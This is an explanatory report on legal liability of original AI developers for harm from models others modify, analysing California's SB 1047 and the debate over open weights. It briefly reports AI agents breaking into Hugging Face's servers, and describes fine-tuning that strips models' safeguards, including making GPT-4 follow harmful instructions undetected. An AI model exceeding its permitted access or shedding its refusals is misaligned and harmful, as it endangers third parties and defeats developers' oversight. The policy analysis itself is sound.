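# Whether original AI developers should answer for harm done with models that others have modified

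## Who builds, modifies and uses a released model

When a company trains and releases an AI model, someone else can modify it, and the modified version can harm a person who dealt with neither of them. Legislators, lawyers and developers disagree about whether the original developer should answer for that harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, treats the question as unresolved.

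### What a developer releases

A general-purpose AI model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer. During training, the developer runs the model over enormous quantities of text, images and other material while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Building a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same review.

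After pre-training, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, which costs less. Fine-tuning can teach the model to follow instructions, read X-rays or refuse to help with a weapon, and anyone who has the weights can do more of it. In this report, a base model is a trained model that others modify, though engineers often use the term only for a model that has just been pre-trained. The original developer is the company or group that trained the base model and decided how to release it.

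Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some are in the weights, as a trained tendency to refuse. Others are separate software, such as filters that scan requests and answers, and some are people at the company who investigate suspicious accounts.

How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on the form of release. With a closed model, the weights stay on machines run by the developer or a licensed host, and users send requests to them. The developer can watch for abuse, close an account, or fix a fault for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them privately. (Most open-weight models are not quite open-source, since their developers keep back the training data and training code.) Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor interviewed for CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable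 to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it. Filters that run on the developer's machines do not apply to downloaded copies. The developer cannot recall those copies either, which is why Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button".

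Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies examples and the developer's machines produce an altered copy that the customer can use but not download. Customers can therefore modify closed models as well as open-weight ones, although the developer of a closed model still holds the only copy and can switch it off. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites researchers who used such a service to make OpenAI's GPT-4 act on harmful instructions without the company's checks catching it.

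### The people along the chain

Williams and colleagues describe a long chain of participants, from suppliers of chips and data to app stores and users. The roles that matter most for responsibility are the original developer, the fine-tuner, the host, the user and the victim. One party can hold several of these roles.

"Fine-tuner" here means anyone other than the original developer who modifies the base model, by any technique. Some fine-tuners are individuals or university groups, and some are multinationals. A few are malicious, but most have ordinary reasons for modifying a model. Original developers lack the time and specialist knowledge to adapt a model to legal drafting or to every minority language, so others do it. Some fine-tuners don't change the weights. They connect the model to tools such as a web browser, or write software around it, known as scaffolding, that breaks a job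 into steps and feeds each result back in, so that the model can pursue a goal with little supervision. The resulting system can do things that the model alone could not.

Modifying released models is common. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) traced 750,495 models linked by descent as of 3 February 2026, including 243,502 fine-tuned models, 270,177 adapters (small sets of extra weights loaded alongside a base model's own) and 124,908 quantized models, whose weights are rounded off so that they run on cheaper machines. Most models in the network had few or no descendants, while a small minority had a great many. A rule that made original developers answer for descendants would therefore fall very heavily on a few of them.

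Many people can also copy or modify a released model in turn. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps the family of one IBM language model, which had 146 derivatives (copies or modified versions). People had made only 18 of them directly from IBM's release and the other 128 from somebody else's derivative. A person who caused harm with one of those 128 would be at least two steps from IBM.

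Researchers commonly count a model as descended from another only if it uses the other's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) treated a model as derived if its maker took another model's weights and then trained, quantized or merged them. Using the same design or code did not count. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, would not count either because no weights are transferred, though it can pass on a good deal of ability and also works on closed models.

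Hosts are the sites and cloud services that store and distribute models, and Hugging Face is the best known. Users run a model or an application built on one. They know best what they intend to do with it, but often know very little about how it fails. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats this mismatch as one reason why liability is hard to assign along the chain. The victim may have no relationship with any of these parties.

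A person without the skill to modify a model can still misuse one that others have modified. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort the people who obtain open weights into four groups, from ordinary users who change nothing to organisations with resources like a developer's own. They concede that modifying the largest models takes serious computing power and skill. But one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download, so the person who does the harm may not know those who removed the safeguards.

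### What a modification can change

Modifying a model can raise the risk of harm by weakening its safeguards, so that it does things it would previously have refused to do, or by adding capabilities it previously lacked. Either can happen on purpose or by accident.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes safety behaviour that a developer installs by fine-tuning as "cheaply reversible when weights are available". CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the usual search term for versions that no longer refuse requests. These search results don't show how capable the models are or what people do with them. Some uses are legitimate. When Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to its own servers in 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its analysts' work as though it were an attack, so the company turned to open-weight models.

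Researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Özcan and colleagues add that standard tests often miss the change. A firm could thus train a model on its customer-service records, check that it answers customers well, and in good faith publish a model much less safe than the one it downloaded.

Gains in capability are usually deliberate, since most people fine-tune a model to improve it. Williams and colleagues report the results of a 2023 paper by Davidson and others, which measured such gains by how much extra training computation a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques studied improved the relevant benchmark by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost under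 1% as much as the original training. The new skill can also have uses that the people who fine-tuned the model did not intend. For example, a security firm that teaches a model to find flaws in its clients' software also makes it able to find flaws in other people's software.

Whether a fine-tuner removes safeguards or adds a harmful ability can affect who is to blame. If the fine-tuner only removes safeguards, any harmful ability was already in the model when the original developer released it, whereas if the fine-tuner adds the ability, their own work is part of what caused the harm. Modifications will often do both, and outsiders may struggle to tell how much each contributed.

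### What it can mean to answer for harm

People who say that a developer "should be responsible" may have any of three things in mind.

One is a duty to take precautions before release. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and protect them against theft and intrusion. A company can break this duty even if no one is harmed, and its model may still be used in a disaster after it has complied. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated checks cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only in use, so the law also needs ways to respond after harm occurs.

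Another is a penalty that a government seeks. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The suit concerns OpenAI's own agents, not a model someone else had modified, and no court has ruled on it, but it shows what a state can ask for. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. He also wants civil penalties, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Such penalties depend on the number of violations, not the size of anyone's loss. At that rate, reaching $600 million would take 240,000 violations, and the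 money would not go to the people who had lost it.

The third is damages, which victims claim for themselves. State and private claims can proceed at the same time. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted eight complaints against the company from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. Of the three, only damages are meant to compensate the victim fully, and victims can collect no more than the defendant can pay. Character.AI, a chatbot company that had poor revenue and had faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors, went bankrupt that same month (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

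A legislature can impose any of these without the others. For example, it could require the original developer to test its model but let victims sue only the fine-tuner.

### An invented case

In 2025, Williams and colleagues found verified examples of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". They suspected this was partly because it is hard to prove that the harm would not have happened without the modification, a difficulty that a hypothetical case avoids.

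An original developer spends $150 million training a model, using 1.5×10^26 arithmetic operations, and publishes the weights. A small firm downloads them and fine-tunes the model for $20,000. The model loses its safeguards in the process, and the firm puts its version online. An unknown person uses that version in a cyberattack that does $600 million of damage. That exceeds $500 million, one of the thresholds for "critical harm" in California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

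The sums are unequal but plausible. The firm spent one dollar for every 7,500 that the developer spent, and the damage is 30,000 times the firm's outlay. For comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one large DeepSeek model. The caution from Tse and colleagues about the largest models still applies, and a firm spending this little would need expertise. The verdict could change depending on two unknowns, whether the firm meant to remove the safeguards and whether the attacker could have done as well with another tool.

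The attacker should answer for the $600 million, because only the attacker chose to do the damage. But nobody knows who the attacker is, and people who carry out cyberattacks seldom have that much money.

The small firm's changes removed the model's safeguards, and it published the result. If it did so knowingly, few people would defend it. If it was an accident, the firm may have lacked both the information and the tests to notice. Either way, a company that spends $20,000 on a model is unlikely to survive a $600 million judgment.

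Claimants would look to the original developer partly because it can probably pay something, but that alone is not a good reason for them to win. Better reasons are that the developer built whatever ability the attacker used, chose to publish the weights, and could examine the model before anyone else had it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes from the economist Steven Shavell the view that liability should sit with whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply, and that a party facing no liability will do too little to prevent harm. Against this, the developer did not remove the safeguards, had never heard of the firm or the attacker, and had no way to stop either once the weights were public. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) contains an argument that stripping a model's safeguards should lower the developer's liability and raise that of the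 parties further down, but it concerns models that customers reach through the developer's own service. Much of the dispute is over whether that argument is stronger for open weights, because the developer has lost control, or weaker, because the developer gave control away.

The host distributed the model file and could have taken it down, but it did not train or modify the model. The case against it therefore depends mostly on what it knew and when.

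The victim did not cause the attack but bears the $600 million loss if the law holds none of the others liable, or only those who cannot pay.

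## What SB 1047 required for modified copies

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. Legislators amended it ten times, both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Before the bill passed, Wiener and his colleagues several times changed how far an original developer's duties would extend once other people had the model.

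### How the bill changed during 2024

The first version, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", mainly those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations or whose performance was likely to be similar. It set no minimum cost. A "derivative model" was any copy of another model, modified or not, or any combination of a model with other software, unless it was "entirely independently trained". The main duties belonged to the developer of a covered model that was not a derivative. If a company had spent $50 million retraining somebody else's model, the result would still have been a derivative, and the original developer would still have had the duty to take precautions.

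Those precautions depended on whether the model had a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use it to cause mass casualties with certain weapons, $500 million of damage, or something comparable, and that doing so would be significantly harder without a covered model. A capability counted even if it would appear only after fine-tuning and other changes "performed by third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities". So a developer could not call a model harmless because it refused dangerous requests if a skilled outsider could train the refusals away. The clause did not limit how much the experts could spend.

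A developer could avoid most of the duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, after allowing for a safety margin and for later modification. Before release, developers who could not certify this had to put in place reasonable safeguards that prevented people from doing critical harm with a derivative or using the model to make one that did such harm. Developers also had to place reasonable requirements on whoever made derivatives.

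Wiener's draft required developers to be able to shut down a model until they could certify it, together with all copies and derivatives on machines in the possession of "a person". The draft did not limit that phrase to the developer's own machines. On a strict reading, developers could not have published the weights of an uncertified model, because they cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

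The first amendments kept both the hazardous-capability clause and the duty to place requirements on makers of derivatives, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 20 version. That version also treated a developer who wrongly certified a model in good faith as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. An April version, reproduced in *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), replaced the certificate with a "limited duty exemption" but kept the same test for getting one. The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on May 21.

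By the time of an Assembly hearing on June 18, the bill distinguished derivatives from new models by how much computation went into fine-tuning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) gives the threshold as 3×10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much computation became the developer of a new covered model. If they used less, the result was a derivative and the original developer kept the duties. The threshold was 30% of the computation that made a model covered in the first place, so only a very large project would have reached it.

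The bill now also set a $100 million minimum for the original training run, which excluded smaller developers entirely. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* quotes Wiener defending that month's amendments as leaving startups "free to innovate without any new burdens".

The Assembly committee's amendments removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had the same duties. The standard had also softened, and developers now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model or derivative with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. The committee added that developers would need to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, and that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch.

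The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), describing the July 3 version, reported the same threshold at 3×10^25 operations, still with no dollar figure. It warned that developers who licensed their models would need to ensure that licensees could not retrain them to have hazardous capabilities. This is close to impossible for a developer that publishes its weights, and it was one of open-source developers' main objections to the bill.

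Wiener amended the bill again in August, this time in response to industry advice. He dropped the perjury penalty and a proposed state office that would have supervised developers. A fine-tuner now counted as the developer of a new covered model only if it spent more than $10 million as well as using 3×10^25 operations.

The final text also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which shifted the standard from how confident a developer could be that its model was safe enough to how the developer had acted. Reasonable care is the ordinary test in negligence, and California's Civil Code already made people responsible for injuries due to "want of ordinary care or skill", as the Senate Judiciary Committee had noted in the spring. A developer that tested a model thoroughly and still misjudged it would probably have been safer under the August wording than under the earlier versions.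 The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended version 30–9 the next day.

### Who was a developer, and what was a derivative

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that went to the governor covered models trained from scratch with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill treated both as initial training and called whoever did it the "developer". Hardly anyone else had duties, except operators of computing clusters large enough to train such a model, who had to check on their customers.

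A "covered model derivative" could be any of four things:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications that had nothing to do with fine-tuning
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy that someone had combined with other software

The first item made every downloaded copy of a published model a derivative, whoever held it, even though an unmodified copy is not derived from anything in the usual sense.

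"Post-training modification" was a separate, broader term that meant changing what a model could do by any means, including fine-tuning it, giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards or building it into other software. The definition had no minimum cost or amount of computation.

From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have revised both computing thresholds every year, but it could not change the dollar figures, which would rise only with inflation. The agency would therefore have had some power to shift responsibility from one company to another. If it had raised the fine-tuning threshold from 3×10^25 to 6×10^25 operations, a model fine-tuned with 4×10^25 operations would have changed from the fine-tuner's own covered model to a derivative of another developer's.

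### The original developer's duties

Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol with a procedure for testing whether the model, and separately its derivatives, posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. The protocol had to describe in detail how the tests assessed the risks of post-training modification, so a developer that tested only the finished version, with its refusals working, would have broken this rule. The protocol also had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to modify models or to create another covered model.

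Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put in place appropriate safeguards to prevent the covered model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling such a harm, and to ensure that people could trace harmful actions back to the model or derivative responsible. The bill did not define "materially enable", although both the assessment and the safeguards depended on the term.

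The bill also banned developers from releasing a covered model, or a derivative, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The wording of this ban did not mention care, so a developer that had tested diligently but missed a serious danger might still have broken it, because the risk existed whether or not anyone had found it.

The bill's list of factors for judging reasonable care suggests a milder reading. A court was to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. None was conclusive, and the bill did not make clear whether the factors applied to the ban.

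SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down derivatives, protect against theft and tampering, and report incidents involving derivatives to the attorney general within 72 hours, but only for copies they controlled. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned explainer sympathetic to the bill, says that developers of open-weight models therefore had no duty to be able to shut down copies in other people's hands.

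The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) went further and described the liability itself as limited to models that developers "directly control". The enrolled text does not support that. The duties to test, to take reasonable care over safeguards and not to release at unreasonable risk all extended to derivatives, whether or not the developer controlled them. A developer would not have had to track down downloaded copies, but when deciding whether to publish the weights, it would have had to consider what other people might do with them.

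### Three fine-tunes

To apply these definitions, suppose that computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations. This matches the invented case of the $150 million model and Foley & Lardner's estimate that $100 million bought about 10^26 operations in 2024. Three firms fine-tune a covered model. The first uses 10^22 operations, which cost $10,000. The second uses 2×10^25, for $20 million, and the third uses 4×10^25, for $40 million. The last column of the table follows the unsigned summary, which defines a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

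| Fine-tune | February text | June text | Final text, read literally | Unsigned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations, $10,000 | Derivative | Derivative | Neither, unless combined with other software | Derivative |
| 2×10^25 operations, $20 million | Derivative | Derivative | Derivative | Derivative |
| 4×10^25 operations, $40 million | Derivative | New covered model | New covered model | New covered model |

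Under the February text, the original developer would have had to take precautions against the $40 million project, while the firm running it would have had almost no duties. Under the June line, the firm itself would have been a developer and would have had to do its own testing.

The $20 million project stayed below the threshold throughout, so the firm running it would have had no duties as a developer. Yet a firm that can spend $20 million on fine-tuning can presumably afford to test the result, and it may have added the dangerous ability itself.

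The $10,000 fine-tune is the strange case, because the resulting model doesn't seem to be a derivative under the final text unless someone combines it with other software. The only item on fine-tuned copies requires a cost of more than $10 million. The model also falls outside the items for unmodified copies and for copies with changes "unrelated to fine-tuning".

If computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations, the clause, read literally, covers only fine-tunes costing between $10 million and $30 million. The under-1% figure from Williams and colleagues implies that fine-tuning a $150 million model typically costs less than $1.5 million, so most ordinary fine-tunes would have fallen outside the definition.

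A second gap would have opened if computing had become much cheaper. At 20 cents per 10^18 operations, fine-tuning a model with 4×10^25 operations would have cost $8 million. The resulting model would have used too much computation to count as a derivative but cost too little to count as a new covered model.

This reading follows the text but is probably not what legislators meant. The June and July versions had no cost condition for derivatives. The August condition repeats the one for new covered models almost word for word, so a drafter may have put the same phrase into both clauses when only one needed it. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows the same clause in the August 22 text and the enrolled one, so it was not a last-minute copying error.

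Most descriptions of the bill at the time left out the minimum-cost condition. The unsigned summary omits it from its definition of a derivative. The law firm Pillsbury paraphrased the definition as including a covered model that someone had fine-tuned, with no minimum cost. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* came closer to the literal wording, reporting that the bill would have covered derivative projects in which a third party had invested $10 million or more, though its reporter may have been thinking of the threshold for new covered models.

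A judge would have had several ways around this gap. The bill required a liberal interpretation in line with its purposes. The duty to test for modification used the broader term, which had no minimum cost, so the developer would have had to consider $10,000 fine-tunes anyway. The unmodified copy that the small firm originally downloaded also counted as a derivative, so an attorney general could have argued that this copy materially enabled whatever came later. Still, a developer facing a large claim would have had every reason to argue for the literal reading, and that argument would not have been obviously bad.

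### What did not count as critical harm

One exclusion from the bill's definition of critical harm was for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in libraries or on public websites. Other covered models and their derivatives did not count as "elsewhere", so a developer could not have relied on this exclusion by showing that a rival's covered model would give the same answer.

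The bill also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to do the harm. An example would be a hacking program that uses a language model only to translate its menus.

The last exclusion was for harms not "caused or materially enabled by" the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model or derivative. This exclusion matters most for modified copies because it concerns the link between the original developer's own acts and the harm. According to the unsigned summary, judges would probably often have asked whether the developer's act was a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. Under that test, the developer would not have been liable if an attacker could have done the same damage anyway.

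That reading favors developers, and the text doesn't require it. Someone can materially enable an act that would have happened anyway. Lending a burglar a crowbar materially helps with the burglary, even if the burglar had another one in the car. A judge who read "materially enabled" this way would have found more developers responsible than the summary suggests.

### Penalties

Only the attorney general could sue over a breach of a developer's safety duties. For a first violation on or after January 1, 2026 that harmed people or property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the covered model. For any later violation, the limit was 30%. The February version of the bill applied the same percentages to all non-labor costs of developing the model, which would usually have been a larger sum.

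The penalty clause could apply even if no critical harm had happened. The $500 million figure described the kind of disaster a developer had to guard against. For example, a developer could have been penalized if it failed to take reasonable care against such a disaster and that failure led to $3 million of property damage.

Courts could also award damages, including punitive damages, and order a developer to change its conduct. Contract terms that shifted this liability to users were void. The bill left other laws in place, so victims could still bring ordinary negligence claims.

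### The bill applied to the invented case

In the invented case, a small firm's $20,000 fine-tune removed the safeguards from an open-weight model, and an attacker used the result to do $600 million of damage. The base model cost $150 million and took 1.5×10^26 operations to train. Both figures exceeded SB 1047's thresholds, so the model was covered and its maker was a developer. The small firm was not a developer, because at the same price per operation its fine-tune used 2×10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the fine-tuning threshold. The firm, the host and the attacker would have had no safety duties under SB 1047, though other laws would still have applied to them. The attorney general could therefore have sued only the original developer under the bill.

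The bill would also have covered only certain kinds of harm. Under its cyberattack heading, the model had to have carried out an attack on critical infrastructure or given precise instructions for one. A cyberattack that did $600 million of damage to a chain of clothing shops might not have qualified, unless it came under another heading, such as serious crimes that a model commits with little human supervision. If the attacker had used the model only to tidy up some code, the developer would have had a good defense.

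Suppose the model had run an attack on an electricity grid. The case would then have depended on what the developer did before release. The developer could have spent $20,000 fine-tuning the safeguards away, as the firm later did, and then tested whether the stripped model could attack a grid. If it had done this carefully and found no such ability, it would probably have met the standard of care, even though the victims suffered a loss. If it had found the ability and published the weights anyway, it would have had great difficulty explaining why the risk was reasonable.

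The case would be hardest for a court if the developer had never run the test. The developer would have broken its duty to assess modification, but the attorney general would still have had to connect that failure to the attack. The connection would be strong if the test would have revealed the danger. But if the firm had added the grid-attacking ability itself, with data the developer could not have anticipated, the test might not have revealed it.

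If another open-weight model would have served the attacker equally well, the summary's but-for reading would probably have excused the developer, but the broader reading of "materially enabled" might not have.

If the $150 million was all computing cost, the largest penalty would have been $15 million for a first violation, or 2.5% of the damage, and $45 million for a later one. The money would have gone into a state law-enforcement fund.

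If the firm with the $40 million project had done the fine-tuning, it would have been the defendant. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $4 million if a court counted only the fine-tuning, or $19 million if it also counted the computing behind the base model. The phrase "used to train the covered model" could be read either way.

### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He argued that a threshold based on computation and cost could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, more specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He also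 wanted regulation to follow from evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

Despite his veto, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he was open to the state regulating on its own if Congress did nothing. Legislators had until November 30 to override the veto and did not.

Newsom did not mention fine-tuning, open-weight models or one company's responsibility for what another does with its model in his veto message. His remark about smaller, specialized models comes closest, since a cheap fine-tune can be one. A fine-tune of an $80 million model would have escaped the bill, however dangerous it was, because the base model was not covered. But Newsom was criticizing size thresholds in general and did not draw this connection. A legislator could have met all his objections by choosing models according to their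 risks and uses, and still have made original developers answer for modified copies.

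## What open-source developers and academics objected to

Much of the campaign for a veto of SB 1047 was about modified copies of models, though Newsom did not mention them when he vetoed the bill. Through the summer of 2024, computer scientists, investors and members of Congress argued that no company could answer for what strangers did with a model it had published. Wiener and the bill's sponsors replied that the critics had misread the bill, and in several places they had. But the critics were right that the bill would have given original developers duties concerning other people's changes, and Wiener seldom answered that complaint directly.

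### Who objected

Andrew Ng, the founder of Google Brain and an adjunct professor at Stanford, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, both campaigned against the bill for months. Fortune (2024) also listed Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, as an opponent. *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* warned Newsom of a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small business.

Li (2024), in *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, objected that after any misuse of a model, SB 1047 "holds liable the party responsible and the original developer of that model". Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, said open-source developers would "assume indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model".

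Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, predicted in a letter that developers would stop releasing open-source models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She and seven other California members of Congress then wrote to Newsom that it was unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products" (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024).

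Academics were divided. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, replied to Li nine days later in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024). The signatories of *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* told Newsom that they had differing views of the bill and the risks, but that he should sign it.

Some critics had money at stake. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers. On the other side, Wiener's office facilitated Bengio's essay, according to a note under it.

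### The electric motor

Ng (2024) made the fullest case for regulating uses. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter to his newsletter's readers after the Senate passed the bill, he distinguished a technology, which people can apply to many problems, from an application, which meets a particular need. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender, dialysis machine or guided bomb that contains one is an application.

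Ng argued that safety is a property of applications rather than models, a point he credited to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. He compared models to motors, since nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. If a law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, he argued, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. There might then be fewer guided bombs, but there would also be no blenders or dialysis machines.

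In an August essay for TIME, Ng added computers and pencils to the comparison. He argued that applications are also easier to regulate, because legislators can say what they want from each one. His written statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website gives examples such as safe medical devices and underwriting software that doesn't discriminate. Andreessen Horowitz made the related point that federal law already punishes people who build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

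Ng's imaginary motor law is much harsher than SB 1047 was. It makes the manufacturer pay for every harmful use, whatever care it took. Wiener said in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that he had personally rejected automatic liability, and the bill covered only a few kinds of very large harm. A closer equivalent would require the maker of an unusually powerful motor to check whether the motor would let a buyer build a bomb he couldn't otherwise build, a check that would take very little time for an ordinary motor.

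The comparison also leaves out what supporters feared most, that a model can supply the knowledge to build a bomb, whereas a motor supplies only force. In his May letter, Wiener contrasted asking an AI how to make a bomb, which a search engine can answer, with using one to design a novel biological weapon and plan its release. His reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), quoted an expert who had tested one model intensively and thought such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year.

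That testimony described a trend, and in May Wiener had said that the models available then could not cause the harms in the bill. But models differ from motors no matter how good the 2024 models were. A model can also do more than give advice. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, whereas no motor has ever picked a target.

This weakens Ng's claim that safety can't be judged before there is an application. A tester can ask a model for working instructions and have a specialist check them, whereas an engineer can't find a bomb by inspecting a motor. The test will miss some things, especially abilities that appear only once someone adds tools or further training, but it is still much more informative than inspecting a motor.

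Bengio's comparison of AI with cars, electrical appliances and buildings doesn't help much against Ng. Governments regulate all three, but in Ng's terms they are applications, and he would regulate them too. Bengio's better example was an open-source model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use prohibited this but made no difference, because nobody could take the model back. Ng would punish the people doing it, and he had welcomed legislation against deepfake pornography. Punishment works less well when nobody knows who the user is, as in the hypothetical $600 million cyberattack.

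Ng's stronger argument was that there is "no known defense" against fine-tuning that strips out a model's trained refusals. Both sides agreed on this. Ng concluded that it was unfair to hold the developer responsible, since no precaution would work. Bengio thought the decision had to come before release because nothing done afterwards would help. Ng's conclusion is sensible if a model contains no dangerous ability, because removing its refusals will do little damage. But if a model can give a novice rare and lethal expertise, the developer can take the precaution of not publishing the weights. The motor analogy is persuasive for most models, but it doesn't help a developer find out whether its own model has such a dangerous ability.

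### Research and small developers

Ng's other main argument, which Li and Lofgren shared, was that the bill would hurt universities and startups, even though they would never have had duties under it. Training a leading model costs far more than they can pay, so they work with models that larger companies give away. If those companies had to answer for other people's modifications, which they can't control, they would protect themselves by publishing less, and universities and startups would lose access to these models.

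Startups and universities relied on open models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that many startups used open-weight models because they could not afford to train their own. Brooks (2024), head of public policy at the model developer Stability AI, wrote in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that Meta's Llama 3 had more than eight million downloads in a month. Li asked how universities would train computer science students without access to suitable models. Ng added in TIME that academics need open models to find safety problems in them.

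Supporters usually replied by citing the bill's cost threshold. Bengio pointed out that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, and Wiener promised that "teenagers tinkering with open model weights at home" would have no obligations. Both statements were accurate, and Li conceded that academic models fell below the threshold. But the objection was about losing access to models, and a university exempt from every clause could still suffer if Meta stopped publishing them.

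The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, acknowledged in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that no openly available model had yet reached the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill would therefore have covered none of the open models that universities were then using. According to data that Andreessen Horowitz cited, however, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B had already passed 3×10^25, and training computation was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate a successor would have crossed the threshold within a year, so the worry about the next generation of models was reasonable.

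It is harder to say whether a developer would have withheld such a model. Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz both cited Meta's decision not to release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union. That decision is evidence that a company will keep a product out of a place whose rules it dislikes, but it is little evidence of how a company would respond to liability for derivatives. Meta also went on publishing elsewhere.

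The bill was fairly clear when tests on a model stripped of its safeguards found nothing dangerous or something plainly dangerous. The critics' case depends on the models in between, where tests are inconclusive. Lofgren thought most tests would be inconclusive because standard evaluations for critical harm did not yet exist. Ng (2024), in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, imagined a prosecutor persuading a jury, years later, that safeguards that had once seemed reasonable were not.

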